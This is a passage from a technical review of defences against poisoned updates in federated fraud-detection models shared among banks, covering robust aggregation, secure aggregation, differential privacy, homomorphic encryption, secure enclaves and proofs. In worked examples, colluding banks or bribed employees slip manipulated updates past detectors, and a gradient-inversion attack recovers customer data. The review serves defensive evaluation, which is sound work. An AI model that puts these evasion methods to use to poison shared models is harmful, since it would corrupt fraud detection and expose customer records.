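|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 5% | 27% | 5% |
| Clothing | 100 | 18% | 47% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 22% | 79% | 25% |
| Faces | 20 | 23% | 56% | 25% |
| Phone motion sensors | 30 | 5% | 26% | 9% |
| Shopping records | 40 | 17% | 47% | 22% |

These are large improvements. The shopping records are the closest to bank data, since they are a table with 600 yes-or-no attributes per customer and 100 classes of uneven size. The method also worked when each participant held only four of the ten digits. Its highest error in that setting was 9% with the trimmed mean and 11% with the median. It failed once half the participants were malicious. One attack then raised the error on digits to 64% with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median.

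The method's weak point is how it chooses which update to copy. In one test on digits, where the coordinator used only the chosen update, two attacks raised the error to 91%, which suggests that the rule had selected manipulated updates. The rule selects from updates near the middle, where an imitator's update is likely to lie. Suppose two of five banks collude and the coordinator adds two copies of a manipulated update. Four of the seven updates are then manipulated, which is enough to control the median. Without the added copies, the median would have withstood two bad banks. The convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming that the added updates come from clean data, which the method doesn't have.

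Fang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the rule and every participant's update but can't see the copies. This assumption is hard to justify, because anyone with that knowledge could work out which update the coordinator would copy. The method did well against two attacks they call adaptive, with errors of about 6% on digits. But both attacks come from a 2019 paper, so they weren't originally aimed at the copying step.

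### Clustering around participants known to be honest

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, avoid relying on an honest majority. The coordinator must instead know at least two participants to be honest, and it uses their updates as a guide:

1. It reduces every update to two numbers with principal component analysis.
2. It takes a distance between two known honest updates as a radius and groups updates that lie close together.
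3. It keeps the group that contains or lies nearest to the known honest updates, and removes members more than three radii from all of them. It also keeps isolated updates for a second look.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. The coordinator groups everything again, so that these points can connect isolated honest updates to the rest, and averages only the real updates in the final honest group.

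The tests used 20 participants for digits and photographs and 50 for news recommendation. Malicious participants decided in each round whether to attack. With 60% of participants malicious, accuracy on the photographs was 80.4% to 81.5% under three attacks, compared with 81.6% without an attack. FLTrust reached 79.4% under one attack but only about 20% under the other two, and the other methods stayed below 20%. On news recommendation, the AUC fell from 0.652 without attackers to between 0.629 and 0.640.

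Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the rule and the honest updates and could simulate the filter before sending an update. The shared model's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% of participants malicious and 94.7% with 60%. They don't name the dataset for this test, but the figures are consistent with their other tests on digits, where accuracy without attackers was 98.6%. The result is encouraging because this is the most demanding test of a detector in the four studies.

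For banks, the result would depend heavily on which two are known to be honest. If they are A and B, the radius is 0.14 and the coordinator rejects any update more than 0.42 from both, including D's honest one. If they are A and D, the limit rises to about 3.2. D's update then passes and E's (−2, −2) still fails, but a much subtler manipulation could get through. The tests also required a participant to have five close neighbours before a group could form around it, so a federation of five would need a looser setting.

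The coordinator would have to audit the two banks to establish that they are honest, and keep checking throughout training. A bribed employee at either bank could corrupt the guide so that manipulated updates pass.

### Compression footprints

Federations often compress updates to save bandwidth, and some compression methods permanently discard detail. In their CRAFT method, Shome and Eiers use this loss to detect manipulated updates. They reason that ordinary training gives honest updates a similar numerical structure, which manipulation can disturb even when an update's size and direction look normal.

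The coordinator decompresses the updates it receives, puts them on a common scale and compresses them again. It does this itself so that participants can't falsify the measurements. For each update, it then records five properties that form the update's footprint: the relative error from compression, the mean squared error, how well compression preserves the update's direction, the change in the share of near-zero numbers, and how much smaller the file becomes.

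Next, the coordinator finds the tightest group of footprints that contains more than half the participants. If a participant's footprint lies at distance $d_i$ from the group's centre, measured in units of the group's radius, its trust weight is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{1+(2d_i)^4}$$

The weight is 0.5 halfway to the edge of the group, 0.06 at the edge and 0.004 at twice that distance. The coordinator then takes a median of the original updates with these weights. No participant is excluded outright, but an honest bank at the edge of the majority group would lose most of its influence.

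The main tests had 25 participants with identical data, nine of them malicious. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others. On shopping records, its accuracy was 81.1% to 82.6% under the six attacks, while the median and Krum each fell below 3% under at least one. DnC was slightly more accurate on these records under every attack, at 81.8% to 83.5%, but it required the number of malicious participants as an input.

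The signal was weakest against an attack that stays close to the honest updates, and it weakened further when participants' photographs differed more. Malicious participants still received only 1.2% of the total weight in that case, compared with 36% under plain averaging. That figure doesn't measure how much weight unusual honest participants lost. Shome and Eiers say the method isn't mainly intended for data that differ strongly between participants, and they didn't test backdoors.

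They did test an attacker who knew the defence but could adjust only the strength of one kind of attack. The adjustment made little difference on photographs or shopping records. On clothing images, it lowered accuracy further and occasionally gave the malicious participants noticeably more weight.

### From images to five or twenty banks

None of these four studies used bank data. The two sets of tests on shopping records suggest that the newer methods can work on tabular data, but they also show how little one result predicts another. Both studies tested the median against an attack of the same name. Accuracy with the median was 51% in the experiment by Fang and colleagues and 2.5% in the one by Shome and Eiers. The first experiment had 8 malicious participants out of 40 and the second had 9 out of 25. They also differed in their models and use of compression. Raj and colleagues criticize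 this kind of inconsistency.

In a small federation, the coordinator also has less information about what a normal update looks like. If honest updates follow a bell curve, an estimate of their standard deviation is typically off by about 8% with 80 honest participants, 17% with 19, and 40% with four. One attacker among five banks can therefore exploit much more uncertainty than 20 attackers among 100 participants, even though 20% are malicious in both cases.

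Short training runs might help the banks by giving small shifts little time to add up. Fang and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds or more, whereas the fraud model in NVIDIA's simulation settled within five rounds. The benefit would be smaller if each training run started from the previous model, because earlier shifts could carry over.

The biggest gap in these tests is probably the attacker's goal. Most of them measured overall accuracy under attacks meant to ruin the model, and the backdoor tests mostly used images with a mark added. Good results on shopping records don't show that a method would detect an attempt to hide one mule network's transfers.

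### What a fair test would require

In a fair test, the testers would first fix the detector's settings using only training runs in which every participant is honest. They would then give the attackers the detector's code and settings, let them try different attacks, and report the detector's worst result. The order matters because a coordinator running a real federation can't go back and choose a better threshold after an attack. Adjusting the detector to a known attack shows only that some setting would have detected it.

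The EnCAgg test comes closest, because the attacker could simulate the rule and the rule's main settings stayed the same across datasets. However, Zhang, Yang and colleagues also compared nine radius settings on the images they used for evaluation. Settings that work on one set of images can fail even on another set of images. In the benchmark, FoolsGold did not run on the photographs because its settings were unsuitable, and some defences needed a lower learning rate when participants' data differed. A bank coordinator would have to choose settings using payment data.

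The testers could build this into the five-bank experiment outlined earlier and set a maximum false-alarm rate for each bank beforehand. They should also run two versions of the test. In the harder one, the attacker sees every bank's update. In the other, the attacker knows the detector but sees only one bank's data and the shared model in each round, which is closer to what a bribed employee could learn. A detector that failed only the harder version could still be useful to a federation that keeps its members' updates secret from one another.

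## Can the coordinator inspect updates that privacy measures conceal?

Banks have a reason to hide their updates, because an update can reveal the customer records behind it. But Krum, FLTrust, FLDetector, the median and the trimmed mean all work on individual updates, so they are useless if the coordinator can't see those updates. In *Achieving security and privacy in federated learning systems*, Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2021) called it an open problem to protect customers' privacy and the shared model at the same time. Researchers have since found several partial solutions, most of which require the banks to trust something new, such as a second server or a chip manufacturer.

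### How an update gives away customer data

Suppose a simple fraud model multiplies each feature of a payment by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a score. A bank trains it for one step on a single payment of $9,500 from a two-day-old account. The step changes each weight in proportion to its feature times the model's error, and the constant in proportion to the error alone. If the error is 0.8, the changes are proportional to 7,600 for the amount, 1.6 for the account's age and 0.8 for the constant. Dividing the first two by the third gives 9,500 and 2, so anyone who sees the update can work out the payment's amount and the account's age.

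A real update adds up the effects of many payments, which are harder to separate. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, separate such combined effects with a technique from codes that recover lost data. Their attacker only observed an honestly trained network for one round, and recovered 94% to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128. They also report large improvements over earlier single-round attacks on eight image and tabular benchmarks.

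In those tests, each participant took one training step per round. A bank that uses federated averaging takes many steps and sends only the net change, which should be much harder to reverse. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) questions whether demonstrations under controlled conditions reflect the risk in realistic deployments, but it studied vision models and doesn't settle the question for other kinds of data. The risk for a bank's update is therefore uncertain, and a bank that can't rule it out may still refuse to send updates that the coordinator can read.

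### Masks that cancel, and tags that don't catch poison

Secure aggregation hides each update behind a random mask that disappears when the coordinator adds the updates together. Suppose two banks agree on a secret number, 7, that the coordinator doesn't know. Bank 1 adds it to both numbers in its update and Bank 2 subtracts it from both of its own. (Real systems use a different random number for each position and wrap the results around a large prime, so that a masked number looks random.)

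| | Update | Mask | What the coordinator receives | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 (honest) | (1, 1) | +7 | (8, 8) | 40 |
| Bank 2 (manipulated) | (−2, −2) | −7 | (−9, −9) | −45 |
| Sum | (−1, −1) | 0 | (−1, −1) | −5 |

When two banks share a mask, the coordinator gets the correct sum of their updates without learning either one. But each bank can subtract its own update from the sum to find the other's. Keeping updates hidden from the other banks too takes at least three banks, with each pair sharing a mask.

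With masks in place, the coordinator can still test the shared model on known frauds to see whether it has got worse, but it can't tell which bank is responsible or build up a history of each bank's updates. Bhaskar and colleagues cite this tension as a reason to look for lightweight signals that reveal little about the data. Their own method needs only the training loss that each participant reports, so it would work alongside secure aggregation. However, a dishonest bank can report a false loss.

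The last column of the table shows a check from DSFL, a secure aggregation system designed for fraud detection across banks. Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, call it a linear integrity tag. The coordinator commits to a random challenge vector $\alpha$ and reveals it once the banks have acknowledged the commitment. Each bank $u$ multiplies its masked update $x_u$ by the challenge, position by position, and adds up the results. The coordinator then checks that the tags add up to the tag of the sum:

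$$\tau_u = \langle x_u, \alpha\rangle, \qquad \sum_u \tau_u = \Big\langle \sum_u x_u,\ \alpha \Big\rangle$$

If the challenge is (2, 3), Bank 1's tag is 2 × 8 + 3 × 8 = 40 and Bank 2's is 2 × (−9) + 3 × (−9) = −45. The tags add up to −5, which matches the tag of the summed updates, 2 × (−1) + 3 × (−1) = −5, so the manipulated update passes.

The check would pass with any challenge, because the equation holds for any numbers the banks send, provided that each bank computes its tag from what it actually sends. The tags would match even if Bank 2 used the wrong mask and turned the sum into nonsense. The coordinator could compute every tag itself, since it has both the masked updates and the challenge. Like a checksum, the tags can catch an update that changes after the bank has tagged it, for example because of a transmission fault or an intruder on the network.

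Panth and Nigam state that the tags detect inconsistent updates, not malicious ones. To address malicious updates, they suggest that future work apply a robust aggregation rule to the decrypted sum. But a median or trimmed mean has to be computed from several separate updates, and the sum has already combined them into one.

They tested DSFL on the full card-fraud dataset that Mohan and colleagues sampled, divided unevenly among ten simulated banks. The shared model had a recall of 91.2%, compared with an average of 68% for models that the banks trained alone. The test set was a fifth of the data and contained about 98 of the 492 frauds, so the difference is about 23 frauds. They don't report precision, and a model can raise its recall just by flagging more payments.

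These figures measure the benefit of sharing a model, not its security. The only attack they show is one malformed update in round 10. The unprotected model never recovered, while DSFL rejected the update and kept learning. Panth and Nigam didn't test a poisoned update with a matching tag, which is what a bank would send if an employee had mislabelled a mule network's transfers.

### Noise instead of masks

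Differential privacy lets the coordinator see each update but blurs it with random noise. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two collections of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record or one participant, and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without that record or participant, so it reveals little about either. The term $\delta$ allows a small probability of exceeding the limit set by $\varepsilon$. To provide this guarantee, a bank usually clips its update to a maximum length $C$ and then adds noise, scaled in proportion to $C$, to every number in the update.

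The noise also makes honest updates less alike, so the coordinator has more trouble telling them from manipulated ones. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* measures this effect on DP-BR-FedAvg, a method that combines clipping, noise and a trimmed mean. The experiment simulated 20 institutions with artificial data in which about 30% of records were positive, far more than the share of fraud in real payments. Five malicious institutions reversed and doubled their updates.

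| Method | Attack | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain averaging | Yes | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Averaging with privacy noise | Yes | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with privacy noise | Yes | 65.1% | 0.119 |

The trimmed mean restored F1 to a little over half its level without an attack, but the noise then removed most of that gain. The combined method's F1 of 0.119 is about four times that of plain averaging, as the paper emphasises, but its accuracy of 65.1% is lower than the roughly 70% that a model would achieve on these data by never raising an alert.

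The privacy that the noise provides is also doubtful. The paper estimates it with the formula

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q}{\sigma}\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where $q$ is the probability that an institution takes part in a given round, $T$ is the number of rounds and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise relative to $C$. With 60 rounds, $\sigma = 0.2$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and the paper's assumption that $q = 1/20$, $\varepsilon$ comes to about 9.3. But all 20 institutions take part in every round of the experiment. That makes $q$ equal to 1 and raises $\varepsilon$ to about 186. The definition would then let an outcome be $e^{186}$ times as likely with an institution as without it, and $e^{186}$ is a number with 81 digits, so the guarantee is meaningless.

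The paper offers the formula only as a rough guide and recommends a more exact method for real deployments. By the same formula, an $\varepsilon$ of 9.3 with full participation would require 20 times as much noise ($\sigma = 4$). In tests with $\sigma$ up to 1.8, the advantage of trimming shrank as the noise increased, so a meaningful privacy guarantee would probably eliminate it in this experiment.

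Banks may not need privacy as strong as that of DP-BR-FedAvg, which is designed to conceal whether a whole institution took part. Members of a bank federation already know who takes part. Roth and colleagues protected individual records instead, and F1 fell by only about 0.04 at their looser privacy setting. Their experiments included no attackers, so the result doesn't show how well a detector would work on the noisy updates.

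### Sums over small groups

Four other approaches hide the individual updates but leave the coordinator something to check:

| Approach | What the coordinator learns | What privacy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Group sums | Sums over several banks | Large enough groups whose members don't collude |
| Scoring under encryption | Each bank's score, such as a similarity | At least two servers that don't collude |
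| Secure hardware | Whatever the agreed program reports | The chip and its manufacturer |
| Proof of a bound | Whether each update is within a limit | The secure aggregation that hides the updates |

The coordinator can use group sums to identify a bank that may have sent a bad update. For example, if nine banks are arranged in a three-by-three grid, the coordinator learns the sum of the updates in each row and each column, and tests how each sum affects the model. If only the second row and the third column make the model worse, the bank where they cross is the suspect. No combination of these sums isolates the updates of fewer than three banks. But if two bad banks are in different rows and columns, four banks come under suspicion and the coordinator can't tell which two are responsible.

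*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses a more efficient arrangement, with 15 participants in eight overlapping groups of four. Each participant has as much privacy as under secure aggregation among four. The coordinator tests each group's combined model on 100 examples and uses the pattern of results to work out which participants are probably malicious. It does this in only one round of training.

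On the CIFAR-10 photographs, five of the 15 participants were attackers who labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the shared model mistook 38.4% of horses for deer. The more effective of FedGT's two versions reduced this to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% that the coordinator would have achieved if it had known who the attackers were. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 76.5%.

The results were worse on photographs of skin lesions, where participants' data differed because they came from different imaging systems. In a single run with no attackers, the same version lowered balanced accuracy from 63.3% to 60.7%. With five attackers, it roughly halved the attack's success, but balanced accuracy fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that the method can flag honest participants with extreme data. It can therefore mistake an unusual bank for an attacker, as can detectors that see every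 update.

DSFL puts the banks into groups whose masks cancel when the group's updates are added together, so as a side effect the coordinator can compute each group's sum. With ten banks in two groups of five, the two sums are too few to identify an attacker in one round, but the groups change every round, so a persistent attacker might become apparent over time.

Group sums suit a federation of 15 banks much better than one of five. A coordinator that knew the sum for all five banks and the sum for A, B, C and D could subtract one from the other to get E's update. Grouping also makes manipulation harder to detect. In a group of four, an update that hides one mule network has only a quarter of its effect on the combined model, and the coordinator's test set might contain too few of the network's transfers to reveal it.

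### Scoring updates under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Addition takes fairly little computation, but detectors also need to compare and sort. A normal program comparing 9,500 with 120 can stop as soon as it detects that the first number has more digits. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that a program working on encrypted numbers has to do the maximum amount of work every time, because when it stopped would reveal something about the numbers.

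*Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) proposes dividing the coordinator's work between two servers. One holds a small set of trusted data and scores each update as FLTrust does. The scoring server obtains only the update's length and its cosine similarity to the reference update. The other server combines the updates using the resulting weights. Neither server can read an update unless the two collude.

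To reduce the cost, they score a shortened version of each update, which they produce by multiplying the original by a random matrix. If the shortened version has $k$ numbers, the squared distance between two updates stays within a fraction $a$ of its true value, with a probability of at least $1-p$, as long as

$$k \ge \frac{4+2\ln(1/p)}{a^2}$$

A shortened update needs about 1,320 numbers to keep the error to at most 10% with 99% certainty, however long the original update is. In the experiments, shortening updates reduced the computation by a factor of 25 to 35. The reduction would be much smaller for a fraud model that has only a few thousand numbers.

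*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) supports a wider choice of detectors, including Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust. Several servers share the work, and the updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest. The participants' encrypted updates are multiplied by the same secret random number, so the servers can decrypt and compare the resulting scores without learning the original values. If the secret number is 2, for example, the five banks' Krum scores from the earlier example (0.07, 0.07, 0.10, 1.87 and 35.21) are all multiplied by four, because Krum uses squared distances. Their order stays the same, so the servers can sort the decrypted scores quickly. However, the servers learn the ratios between the scores, so they could still tell that D is unusual.

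These designs are easy to get wrong. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes vulnerabilities in an earlier scheme of this kind and proposes countermeasures. Qin, Yang and Tang also criticise a method that saves time by letting participants calculate the length of their own updates, because a malicious participant can report a false length.

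A detector also makes the same mistakes when the updates are encrypted. FLTrust, for example, still gives low scores to honest banks whose kind of fraud is missing from the trusted data. The coordinator can't inspect an encrypted update to see why it scored low, so it has to rely even more on the bank's explanation.

### Secure hardware

The coordinator can instead decrypt the updates inside an enclave, the kind of protected processor area that DPFedBank would use for training at each bank. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes how participants can check the enclave before trusting it. The enclave produces a report containing a digital fingerprint of the program it is running, and the report is signed with a key that the chip's manufacturer endorses. If the fingerprint matches the program the banks agreed on, each bank sends its update to the enclave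 over an encrypted connection.

Secure hardware is the most flexible of the four approaches because the updates are unencrypted inside the enclave, so the program can run any of the detectors, including slow ones that cluster updates or compare a bank's update with its earlier ones. The program could report only the combined update and a list of suspicious updates.

The server's operator still controls the messages that go into and out of the enclave, and can return it to an earlier state. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, show that a dishonest operator could use this control to influence whose updates count and to learn individual updates. They propose spreading the work over several servers with secure hardware, which keep a shared record that no one can roll back. Because banks know who should take part in each round, the program could also refuse to produce a result if a bank's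 update was missing, whereas a federation of phones has to expect dropouts.

### Proofs that an update obeys a limit

A bank can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show the coordinator that a statement about its update is true without revealing anything else. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality, and that these proofs can add a check on the contents. The bank might prove that its update is within a length limit, or that it carried out a training step correctly. Neither proof would expose false labels, because a bank can train correctly on mislabelled payments and produce an update of normal length.

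*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, developed partly at J.P. Morgan, in which participants prove that the overall length and largest number of their concealed updates are within set limits. The coordinator removes anyone whose proof fails and still gets the sum of the remaining updates. A malicious participant can then affect the result only by sending a false update within the limits.

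This gives the same protection as clipping and has the same weakness. In the five-bank example, E could still pull the average far from the honest one with an update just within a limit of 1.5. Unless the banks reveal the lengths of their updates, the coordinator also can't adapt the limit each round and has to use a fixed one, which Allouah and colleagues found ineffective against flipped labels.

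The proofs are practical for a small model, taking about one second to generate for an update of roughly 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for one of roughly 16,000 on a single thread of an Apple M4 chip. But Armadillo as a whole doesn't suit banks, because the tested version uses a committee of 512 participants to help decrypt the sum and assumes that at most 5% of participants are corrupt. Banks could use similar proofs with a simpler way of adding up the updates.

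A failed proof is stronger evidence than a high anomaly score, because an honest bank with working software can always scale down its update to meet the limit. *VeilFL* (2026) describes how a consortium whose members submit updates anonymously could link confirmed faults from the same unknown member and reveal that member's identity only after a required number of faults. This protects a bank that has made a single technical mistake, but it doesn't help detect a bank that manipulates the model while always staying within the limits.

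### Branches of one bank and rival banks

How much of this protection a federation needs depends on who its participants are. Branches of one bank usually belong to the same legal entity, and the head office may already have access to their transactions. If so, there is little point in hiding the updates from it. The head office can use any detector and check a flagged branch's labels against the records. It may not need federated learning, unless the data are too large to move or must stay in a particular country. A foreign subsidiary is more like a separate bank, because local law may prevent the parent from seeing the subsidiary's customer records.

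The legal barrier is higher between separate banks. Panth and Nigam say that European and Californian privacy laws prohibit banks from sharing personal data without explicit consent, and that this consent is impossible to obtain for routine monitoring. This overstates the European rules, which allow other legal grounds for using personal data. But the banks would still have to establish one of those grounds, and they have commercial reasons to keep customer data from their competitors. Rival banks would find it particularly hard to accept the method used by Carney and colleagues, in which participants test one another's updates.

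Competing banks may still be willing to show their updates to a neutral coordinator. A credit bureau such as KKB in Turkey already holds records on many banks' customers, so hiding updates from it would protect less than hiding them from other banks. The banks' remaining worry would be that the coordinator might treat some of them unfairly.

Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a system in which the coordinator sees every update, excludes those that point in a different direction from the average, and publishes a proof that it followed this rule. The other participants can check the proof without seeing anyone else's update. In tests on handwritten characters, tweets and artificial tabular data, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On the handwritten characters, the system classified every participant correctly under five of six attacks, and 81% to 91% of them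 under the sixth.

The proof also conceals which participants the coordinator excluded, and how many. This gives an attacker less information about how to get past the detector, but an honest bank wouldn't know that the coordinator was discarding its updates. A bank federation would probably do better to tell each bank privately when the coordinator excludes it, so that the bank can object, even though an attacker would also learn something from this.

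If the banks don't trust any single coordinator, secure hardware is probably the most practical option for a small federation. It can run the same detectors as a coordinator that sees everything, and it can keep each bank's history encrypted. The banks could also program it to release flagged updates to an independent investigator, but they would have to agree on the conditions for release before training starts, because an investigator can't examine an update that the program has already deleted.
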